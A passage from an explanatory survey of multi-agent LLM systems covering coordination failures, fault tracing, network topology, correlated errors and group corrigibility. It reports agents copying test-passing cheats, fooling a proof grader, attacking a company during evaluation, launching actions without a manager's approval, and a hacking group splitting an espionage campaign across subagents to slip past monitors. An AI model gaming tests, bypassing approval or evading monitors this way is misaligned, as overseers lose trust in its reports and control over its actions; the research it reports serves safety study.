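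Coordination problems also persist in small recent models. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) trained models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to share information, but the proportion of conversations with a coordination failure fell only from 67.8% to 62.0%. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies 3,211 failed runs. Random samples of 50 runs were enough to find every broad category of failure, but some specific faults, such as poor information sharing, were so rare that even a sample of 2,000 runs could miss one of them.

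The categories of failure depend on the kind of team. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that have separate principals and private information. Some new failure modes appear in these teams, and three of the original 14, including the loss of a shared conversation history, don't arise.

### Cheating that agents copy

Agents can spread bad conduct as well as mistakes. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, though the number of separate agents is closer to 12,000 because each was counted once for every round it worked.

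Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the visible tests had the wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited bypassing tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and required agents to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer only for that input.

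In Vaid's experiment, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams where they could read their teammates' latest code, labeled as accepted or rejected by the system. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, when the record was still empty and there was nothing to copy, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 single agents that read the sentence, 30 cheated, and when Vaid removed it, only 4 of 68 team agents did.

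### Influence or similarity

A comparison within live teams can't prove that agents copy one another, because teammates run the same model on the same problem. If the problem encourages cheating, several of them may cheat independently. Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) note more generally in *Agentic Microphysics* that researchers can't separate the effects of interaction, shared models and timing just by observing a population. To separate them, researchers have to change one condition and hold the others fixed.

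Vaid planted the record that the agents saw. In most of the experiments, Vaid gave every group the same 14 problems, six times each, and changed only one feature of the record, so any difference larger than chance must come from what the agents saw. The share of gpt-5.6-luna agents that cheated rose from 44% with no accepted cheat in the record to 96% with one. For GPT-4.1, it rose from 9% to 86%.

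The same method isolates the effect of rejecting a cheat. Agents copied the same code much less often when it was labeled "rejected" instead of "accepted", but most still copied it. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%. A rejected cheat doesn't imply that cheating is allowed, but it still contains code that passes the faulty test, and the agents had no honest way to pass it.

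In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat (34%) also cheated. Vaid takes this as evidence that rejection offers little protection. But the experiment had no group that saw an empty record. In other experiments, a third or more of the agents with an empty record cheated once they knew how acceptance worked, so the 34% doesn't show how many agents copied the rejected code. Nobody has yet tested whether removing rejected cheats from the record stops the spread.

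### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were honest. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

This contrast probably overstates the influence of neighbours. On one of the problems, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, and the 2% seems to include them. If so, part of the contrast comes from differences between the problems. The planted cheater's six neighbours made up about 3% of the 191 live agents, but 11% of agents cheated in the first round when the honest agents stayed silent, so most of them can't have copied the planted cheat. Seeing honest teammates fail may be one reason they cheated. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest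 teammates fail the test, while none cheated after seeing an empty record.

The share of cheaters in these networks rose to 30% within three more rounds, but was only 12% when the planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. In smaller teams, warnings worked well if they came early. After one warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one already accepted into the record.

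The bad conduct carried over to new problems within a conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect disappeared.

Fourteen of the 17 experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, and all 17 used programming problems with a single faulty test. Susceptibility varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. However, Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so one company's models aren't always more resistant.

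The problem of similarity returns in cases outside such experiments. When OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face, one agent shared a wrong idea of how the evaluation would score their task, and later agents accepted it, according to *Interactive Alignment* (2026). Anderson reports that agents also cited their peers' actions as a reason to continue the attack. But he notes that agents would probably have found the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may have attracted agents that needed little persuasion.

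Agents that object may also lack the means to stop others. In a Google DeepMind study described by the technology site tbreak, about 100 agents worked on mathematical proofs and shared their methods in a library. After the agents had genuinely solved 37 problems, one agent's way of fooling the grader spread through the library, and the agents used it to pass off fake solutions to the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents audited the fakes, warned others or complained, but none could remove the method.

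### Ideas that spread less easily

Ideas unrelated to an agent's task seem to spread less well. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) study ideas that lead an agent to pass them on, such as a love of whales or a belief that AI should rule over humans. They had a language model repeatedly rewrite the starting messages and kept the versions that spread best.

In one setting, six agents worked on a shared programming project. In the other, agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost everything except their files. Papadopoulos and colleagues derive the same threshold as the simple model. If each meeting passes the idea on with probability p, the idea spreads when an agent meets more than 1/p others.

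The probability p that an agent infected the next one depended heavily on where it saved the idea. Some agents copied the idea into a file that the system adds to their instructions whenever they start. These agents infected the next agent 55% of the time, so two meetings each would be enough for the number of infected agents to grow. Agents that saved it elsewhere often overlooked it later and infected the next agent only 17% of the time, so growth would require six meetings each.

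Several things held the ideas back:

- Harmful ideas spread less than harmless ones. In the pair setting, Claude Haiku 4.5 never spread a harmful ideology.
- Agents with a task to do often forgot to pass the idea on.
- In the programming team, few ideas got past a single agent that linked the source to everyone else.
- A short warning about self-spreading ideas gave agents almost complete immunity, even against messages developed to overcome it.

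The researchers also found no sign of a very successful case on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They conclude that the risk is real but currently limited. More capable models usually resisted better, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 to messages that asked agents to carry out an action. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to them.

These results are compatible with Vaid's. An agent that copies a cheat gets what its task seems to demand, and an accepted label suggests that the system approves. Adopting a foreign idea, by contrast, requires the agent to turn away from its task. Warnings about strange messages may therefore do little to stop agents from copying a shortcut that looks like good work. Anderson agrees that the spread of ideas is easy to mitigate at present, but suspects that researchers find it hard to invent the ideas that would take hold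 among agents.

### Tracing a failure to its source

To repair a team of agents, someone has to find where the fault entered. Suppose a research agent misreads a price in step 3, a second agent uses the wrong price in a budget in step 7, and a supplier rejects the order in step 12. The failure first becomes visible in step 12, although the error occurred in step 3.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls a step decisive if correcting it would have saved the run. Several steps can meet this condition, so the standard benchmarks take the earliest:

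$$i^* = \min\{\, i : \text{the run succeeds if step } i \text{ is corrected} \,\}$$

Here the definition identifies step 3 and the research agent, even though a check by the second agent might also have saved the run. The definition locates the origin of a fault, which is not always the best place to add protection.

Researchers measure how often a failure attribution method identifies the right step and how often it identifies the right agent. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that identifying the agent is usually easier, because an agent may act many times in a run.

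*DeFA* (2026) presents one of the newest methods, which links each step to the earlier steps it drew on and the later steps it affected. In its main test, the method found the exact step at fault in up to 52.7% of failed runs. It beat the strongest competing method by 7.6 to 9.8 percentage points, depending on which language model did the tracing.

Scores are higher on Who&When Pro, a benchmark with 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), each run originally succeeded but failed after a single error was inserted, so the cause of the failure is known. On the text runs, a language model that read the log step by step found the exact step 66% to 72% of the time, came within three steps about 87% of the time, and identified the right agent 66% to 75% of the time. *DeFA* did better on both step and agent, but named the type of error correctly in only 34% to 41% of cases.

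Natural failures may be harder to trace than inserted errors, since they can have several causes and an inserted error may stand out. The benchmark's files can also reveal where the error is, so *BLADE* (2026) removes that information before testing. *DCFA* (2026) reports that existing tracing methods perform worse on long logs. According to *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026), most of these methods also ignore which agents could communicate with which, although this could rule out many possible sources of a failure.

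Someone also has to notice a failure before tracing its cause. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that faulty runs often finish without a clear error signal, and that AI judges given the same final answers can disagree about the causes. For now, these methods are more useful for narrowing the search for a cause than for assigning blame automatically.

### Which topologies tolerate a faulty member

Where a fault starts can matter more than the network's overall shape. Xie and colleagues planted an error in two frameworks with a star topology. The error reached every agent when it started at the hub (the orchestrator), but only 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other when it started at an outer agent (a worker).

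Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, tested faulty messages in more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks. They lost, delayed, shortened or altered messages in three kinds of team:

| Team | How evidence reaches the final decision | Success with faults |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | From the worker through a verifier | 3.3% |
| Hierarchical | From the worker to a supervisor, who decides | 3.2% |
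| Flat | Through a verifier, and also directly from the worker | 53.0% |

The flat team does better because it has a second copy of the evidence. When a message from the worker to the verifier was lost, the second copy raised success by more than 66 percentage points. When the fault affected an earlier message, such as the request to the worker, the topologies differed by less than 0.7 points. Five of the six faults in the main experiment affected the handoff from worker to verifier, which favours the flat team.

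Switching to a flat team rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of failed runs, while switching to another model rescued at most 4.5%. But the worker sent the direct copy before the fault occurred, so if the worker itself had been wrong, both copies would have contained the same error. The experiment is therefore good evidence about unreliable messages but provides little evidence about unreliable agents.

Some messages were also harder to protect because they looked normal. When a message was readable but missing part of the evidence, 76.2% of the resulting failures gave no immediate sign, whereas a lost message usually caused a visible delay or a halt.

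Loops that let later agents send work back can also help a team survive faults. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that teams with such loops survived more than 40% of the faults that made a one-way pipeline collapse. In *ResMAS* (2026), a hierarchical team tolerated errors better than a centralized one with the same number of agents and links. This is compatible with the poor result for Zhou's hierarchical team, which had only one worker and one supervisor, so there was no alternative route.

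More links don't always protect a network better. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) found that information survived better when agents could reach each other directly than in chains and trees. Information was also lost where several branches merged, because the merging agent often left out what only one branch had reported. Studies that compare topologies may also vary how the team decides. In *Corrupting Ties* (2026), densely linked agents vote, while in stars and chains one agent decides, so the decision method could explain differences that seem to come from the links.

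Kim and colleagues' error-amplification figures estimate extra work rather than the spread of wrong answers, so they don't settle the question either. The classical bounds for reaching agreement when some members are faulty do favour dense networks, but they assume honest agents follow a fixed rule instead of believing whatever they hear most often.

An extra link is therefore most useful when it lets an agent compare a claim with its source. In the sorting example, a direct link from Case to Order would let Order notice if Test had garbled Case's plan. If the plan itself was wrong, Order would receive the same mistake twice and would have to run the code to find it.

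## What the drawn network leaves out

Agents that run the same model with similar instructions tend to respond to a problem in the same way, so they can make the same mistake even when no channel connects them. A diagram of agents and channels shows them as separate nodes, which makes their answers look like independent evidence.

### Agents that err together

Besides the 18 of 30 game-building agents that chose the same branch name, Anthropic describes other cases of agents making the same choice. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a group had to create something impressive, over half of the agents built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents that flooded the job queue ran programs that requested a slot 30 times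 a second, which might have worked if only one agent had done it.

A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much evidence such agents provide together. Suppose n agents each make an estimate with variance σ², and any two estimates have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big]$$

Independent estimates would have an average with variance σ² divided by their number. The group is therefore worth

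$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent opinions. Ten agents with ρ = 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8. Adding agents soon stops helping, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ.

| Correlation ρ | 3 agents | 10 agents | 100 agents | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Correlation also weakens protection against faulty members. Seven agents can tolerate two faulty ones under the 3f + 1 bound. If each agent fails on 10% of tasks, more than two will fail on 2.6% of tasks when their failures are independent, and on 10% when they all fail on the same tasks.

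*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) applies the formula to five models that voted on whether software packages were relevant to cryptography. The number of "yes" votes per package varied 3.1 times as much as it would have if the votes were independent, so the five models were worth about 1.6 independent models. But this calculation treats all agreement as redundancy, even when the models agree because they are right, so five perfect models would count as one. For a vote, it matters more whether the models are wrong on the same items.

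Voting among copies of one model can still help, up to a limit. According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), as copies are added, the vote's accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on seven out of ten questions, and 20% of the time on the other three, where it usually gives the same wrong answer. One copy is right 48% of the time on average. Adding many copies raises the vote's accuracy toward 70%, but no higher.

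Discussion can make the agents even more alike. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested teams of up to 30 agents running the small model Qwen2.5-7B. The agents answered alone, then read everyone's answers and revised their own twice. However large the team, its answers were only as varied as those of about 1.2 independent agents on two multiple-choice tests and 1.8 on mathematics problems. When 30 agents reconsidered only their own answers to the mathematics problems, the results were as varied as those of about six independent agents. Reconsidering without seeing other agents' answers raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points, and debate changed this result by at most 3 points. Most of the benefit of debate therefore seems to come from agents reconsidering their own answers.

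Of the changes Bertalanič and Fortuna tested, only mixing models from different families raised the limit. But models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often gave the same wrong answer, especially if they shared a developer or architecture, and that more accurate models had more correlated errors. One model from Google and one from Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although there is no publicly stated connection between them.

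*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. At a correlation of 0.78, three forecasters are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, though. If two forecasters both give an event a 50% chance, they make the same error whether or not it happens, even if they reasoned independently.

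The best fix is to mix model families and then measure how often the models fail on the same tasks, using tasks with known answers. Anderson likewise recommends monitoring a group of agents with a different model, ideally one from another family. Clashes over names or time slots are easier to prevent because the agents only need to make different choices. A program can number the agents and assign each a name or slot.

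### Channels nobody drew

Shared resources can create channels that nobody intended, but a designer can work them out from the agents' permissions. Let $W_{ur}$ be 1 if agent u can write to resource r, and let $R_{vr}$ be 1 if agent v can read it. The number of resources through which u can reach v is

$$H_{uv} = \sum_r W_{ur}R_{vr}$$

Suppose Case and Order, the two programmers in the sorting example, can write to a repository that all four agents can read. Test can write to a list of bugs that both programmers can read. These permissions create four channels that the message graph lacked. Case and Order can now reach each other directly, and both can reach Docs, which no message could reach before. A larger group can have far more of these channels than declared ones. A folder that 50 agents can all read and write creates 2,450 one-way channels.

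Agents can coordinate through shared resources that don't appear in a drawing of their network. Price-matching sellers did this through a public list of offers, and agents that copied cheats found them in a record of accepted code. In 2026, agents under evaluation at more than one company coordinated through shared resources that nobody had intended as communication channels. A tool like AgentFlow can find a shared object in a team's own code, but it can't be expected to find every outside service the agents can use.

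According to Pierucci and colleagues, a map of who can address whom also omits details such as what each agent can see and after what delay, whether agents act in turn or at once, what they remember, and which tools they share. In one of their experiments, agents read a simulated news feed in which the researchers separately varied an item's number of likes and its position.

Changing one condition at a time can also help distinguish a hidden channel from a common cause. If the agents stop making matching choices once each has its own copy of a shared folder, the folder was probably carrying information between them. If their choices still match, the cause is more likely to be the shared model, the instructions or another channel.

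Security practitioners recommend limiting agents' permissions to prevent conflict, and this also removes unwanted channels between agents. Agents whose results are supposed to be independent should have separate resources. Agents that are meant to cooperate need to share some resources, so the practical option is to log who reads and writes them.

### Members that come and go

An orchestrator can start a hundred subagents for one job and stop them when they finish. Anthropic notes that people can also copy an agent or give it a different purpose at any time. A diagram of the network may therefore be out of date within hours.

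Most of the formal models described so far avoid this problem by fixing the set of agents. This is true of coordination graphs, Dec-POMDPs and the system definition by Kim and colleagues. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov let the edges change between rounds, and Yue and colleagues separate a system's template from the graph of a particular run. A natural extension is to use a separate message matrix $M_t$ for each hour, with empty rows and columns for agents that don't exist at the time. If agents can pass on a message only in a later hour, information can travel from one agent to another within T hours when the corresponding entry is above zero in

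$$(I+M_1)(I+M_2)\cdots(I+M_T)$$

The identity matrix I represents agents keeping what they already know. Suppose Case can message Test only in the first hour, and Test can message Order only in the second. Case's plan can then reach Order. If the hours were swapped, it couldn't, although a diagram of all the links used that day would look the same. Even with the original timing, the plan won't reach Order if someone replaces Test between the two hours and deletes its notes.

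Copying an agent also passes on information that doesn't appear in any message log, because the copy starts with everything the original had in memory. Copying can distort votes too. A group with f faulty agents needs at least 3f + 1 members to guarantee agreement, so a group of ten can easily tolerate one faulty agent. If that agent makes three copies of itself, four of the 13 members are faulty, and the group is only just large enough. With a fourth copy, five of the 14 members are faulty, and the group would need 16. This is called a Sybil attack. The usual defence is to have a program outside the agents' control issue their identities. That program could also record when each agent was started, copied or stopped, and give all copies of an agent a single vote.

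*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) addresses a different risk that arises when a network's membership changes. A corrigible agent accepts human correction, including being shut down. Under the paper's definition, any subagents or successors it builds must also accept shutdown. The paper presents a set of values that meets its conditions for corrigibility over many steps, even if the agent replicates itself. It also proves that no general procedure can decide whether any given agent is still safe after being hacked, although this can be checked over a limited number of steps. These results apply to one agent and what it creates, so they don't cover interactions between separately built agents.

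### When several agents act as one

Anyone who draws a diagram with one node per agent also assumes that single agents are the right unit. In 2022, the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, at Charles University in Prague, pointed out that game theory covers relations between agents at the same level, but that no equally good formalism existed for the relation between a group and its members.

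Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) offer a partial answer in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They count a group as one agent if a simpler model, in which a single agent pursues a goal, correctly predicts the group's behaviour, including after an intervention such as a change in the payoffs.

In their small example, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and receive the same payoff.

| | Agent 2 chooses 0 | Agent 2 chooses 1 |
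|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 1 chooses 1 | 0 | 2 |

A single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1 and 1. Two agents that each respond to the other's current choice can also get stuck at 0 and 0, because either would lower the payoff by switching alone. The one-agent model rules out this outcome, so the pair doesn't count as one agent, even though both want the same thing. If each agent instead assumed that the other would adapt to its choice, both would pick 1 and the one-agent model would be correct.

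A group can also act as one agent when its members have different goals. In a common training method called actor-critic, a critic learns to predict the reward for each action, and an actor picks the action the critic rates highest. Neither has the reward as its goal. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a simple one-step case, the two together behave exactly like a single agent that maximizes the reward. The pair has an incentive to influence its surroundings to get more reward, and someone who analyzed the actor or the critic alone would miss it.

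Whether a group acts as a single agent can depend on how it makes decisions. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much pollution to allow. They changed the citizens' preferences and predicted the results by treating each country as a single agent. Compared with assuming that nothing would change, this reduced the prediction error by 88.6% when countries used the median vote and by 95.0% under a system of payments that makes honest voting the best choice. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the prediction was 9.3% worse than assuming no change.

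A similar test for a team of language-model agents would be to change the payoffs and check whether the members' choices change together, as a single agent's would. In the small example, raising the payoff for 0 and 0 to 3 would make a single agent switch to 0 and 0, but two separate agents might stay at 1 and 1. But the theory describes stable outcomes, so it is less suited to agents that are still learning or whose strategies keep changing.

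### Correctable agents in an uncorrectable group

If a group can have goals that its members lack, it can also lack safety properties that every member has. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove this for corrigibility. Their model builds on an earlier one with a single agent, which can act at once, wait for a human's approval or switch itself off. The human knows the action's true value u but sometimes makes mistakes, and approves it with probability

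$$\frac{e^{u/\beta}}{e^{u/\beta}+1}$$

where a larger β means more mistakes. The agent is unsure about u and has a normally distributed belief with mean μ and standard deviation σ. It prefers to wait exactly when

$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

An agent defers to the human if it is uncertain enough and thinks the human is reliable enough. With σ = β = 1, it defers as long as μ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

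In the two-agent example, each agent controls one advertising campaign, and a single manager oversees both. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the result is worth 0.4 times the value of the first plus 0.6 times the value of the second. The table shows what agents 1 and 2 expect from each combination of choices.

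| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps its campaign | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 scraps its campaign, agent 1 prefers waiting (0.49) to launching (0.48), and the same holds with the roles reversed. So each agent is correctable by itself. But if agent 2 waits, agent 1 does better by launching, and agent 2 then does better by launching too. The only stable pair of pure strategies is for both to launch without approval. Waiting is risky for each agent because the manager might run only the other campaign, which the waiting agent expects to do harm.

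The margin between 0.49 and 0.48 is tiny, but the example also works for agents further from the limit of correctability. Applying the paper's threshold to what each agent adds when the other launches shows that "both launch" is stable whenever each agent values its own campaign above 0.3 and the other's at the negative of the same number. Agents with values between 0.3 and 0.5 are still correctable alone.

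Agrawal and colleagues prove that correctable agents always form a correctable group, whatever its size, if the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values. In that case, the other agent's action changes the value of all of an agent's options by the same amount. Even a constant bonus for acting together can break this result.

The model rests on strong assumptions. The detailed analysis covers two agents that choose at the same moment, can't communicate, don't update their beliefs and know what each other believes. The true payoff is the same for both agents and the human, so the failure arises without any conflict of interest. The agents must also be able to act without approval, and removing that ability would be the most direct fix where it is practical. Agrawal and colleagues suggest designing tasks so that their values nearly add up, or rewarding agents for waiting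 together. They also think communication might help, or might let agents mislead each other.

Expectations can matter as much as payoffs. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues use two nations' cyber-defence systems as an informal illustration. Each system gets 6 if both wait for approval and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. The situation is stable if both wait or if both act. A system does better by acting only if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that the other will act, so a credible promise to wait could prevent the worse outcome in which both act.

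Monitoring can fail at the group level too. Anderson describes a hacking group that used Claude for an espionage campaign in 2025. The hackers split the work into parts that looked harmless and gave them to separate subagents, so checks on each part missed the campaign's purpose. A monitor would have had to examine the combined work to detect it.

### A town that barely adjusted

Groups can also perform poorly at tasks their members seem able to handle. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, simulated a tourist district in Pokhara, Nepal, with 100 agents and 762 businesses. The agents worked shifts and bought food, and those who owned businesses could set prices and pay wages. The main runs lasted two simulated weeks. About 96% of the agents' economic actions succeeded.

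In runs with 6 tourist arrivals per hour, business revenue was 4.62 times as high as in runs with 0.5, because 1.50 times as many businesses made sales and each earned 3.07 times as much. But wages were only 1.03 times as high, a difference that could easily be chance, so they fell from 90% to 20% of revenue. Owners changed the prices of only about 0.3% of the 3,981 menu items.

Money given directly to agents hardly circulated either. Twenty randomly chosen agents received 5,000 rupees each, and 13 simulated days later they still had 96.7% of it. They spent an estimated 3% to 4% of the money, compared with 20% to 50% for human households that receive a windfall. A diagram of this economy would correctly show links from tourists to businesses, from businesses to workers and from workers back to businesses, but very little of the extra money moved beyond the first link.

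Part of this rigidity comes from the simulation's design. The menus started with fixed prices, and agents used the price-setting tool only about 18 times per run. Regmi and colleagues didn't test whether reminding owners that they could raise wages would have changed the result. The agents also kept inviting each other to talk although about 97% of invitations failed, mostly because of a limit on simultaneous conversations. The researchers set this limit, but the agents showed no sign of adapting to it, despite a clear error message.

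All the agents in a run used the same model, so a tendency to leave prices alone would have affected every owner at once. Replacing the model, Qwen3.8-27B, with gpt-oss-20b changed every outcome the researchers compared, and median wealth fell by 22.9%. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy. The researchers didn't test a town with a mix of models.

Wealth ranks in the town changed more over longer periods. The correlation between agents' wealth ranks at the start and end of a run was 0.964 after two weeks, 0.832 after 12 weeks and 0.752 after 26 weeks. Only four runs lasted 12 weeks and one lasted 26, so the speed of this change is uncertain. But the distribution of wealth would have looked almost fixed in a study that stopped after two weeks.
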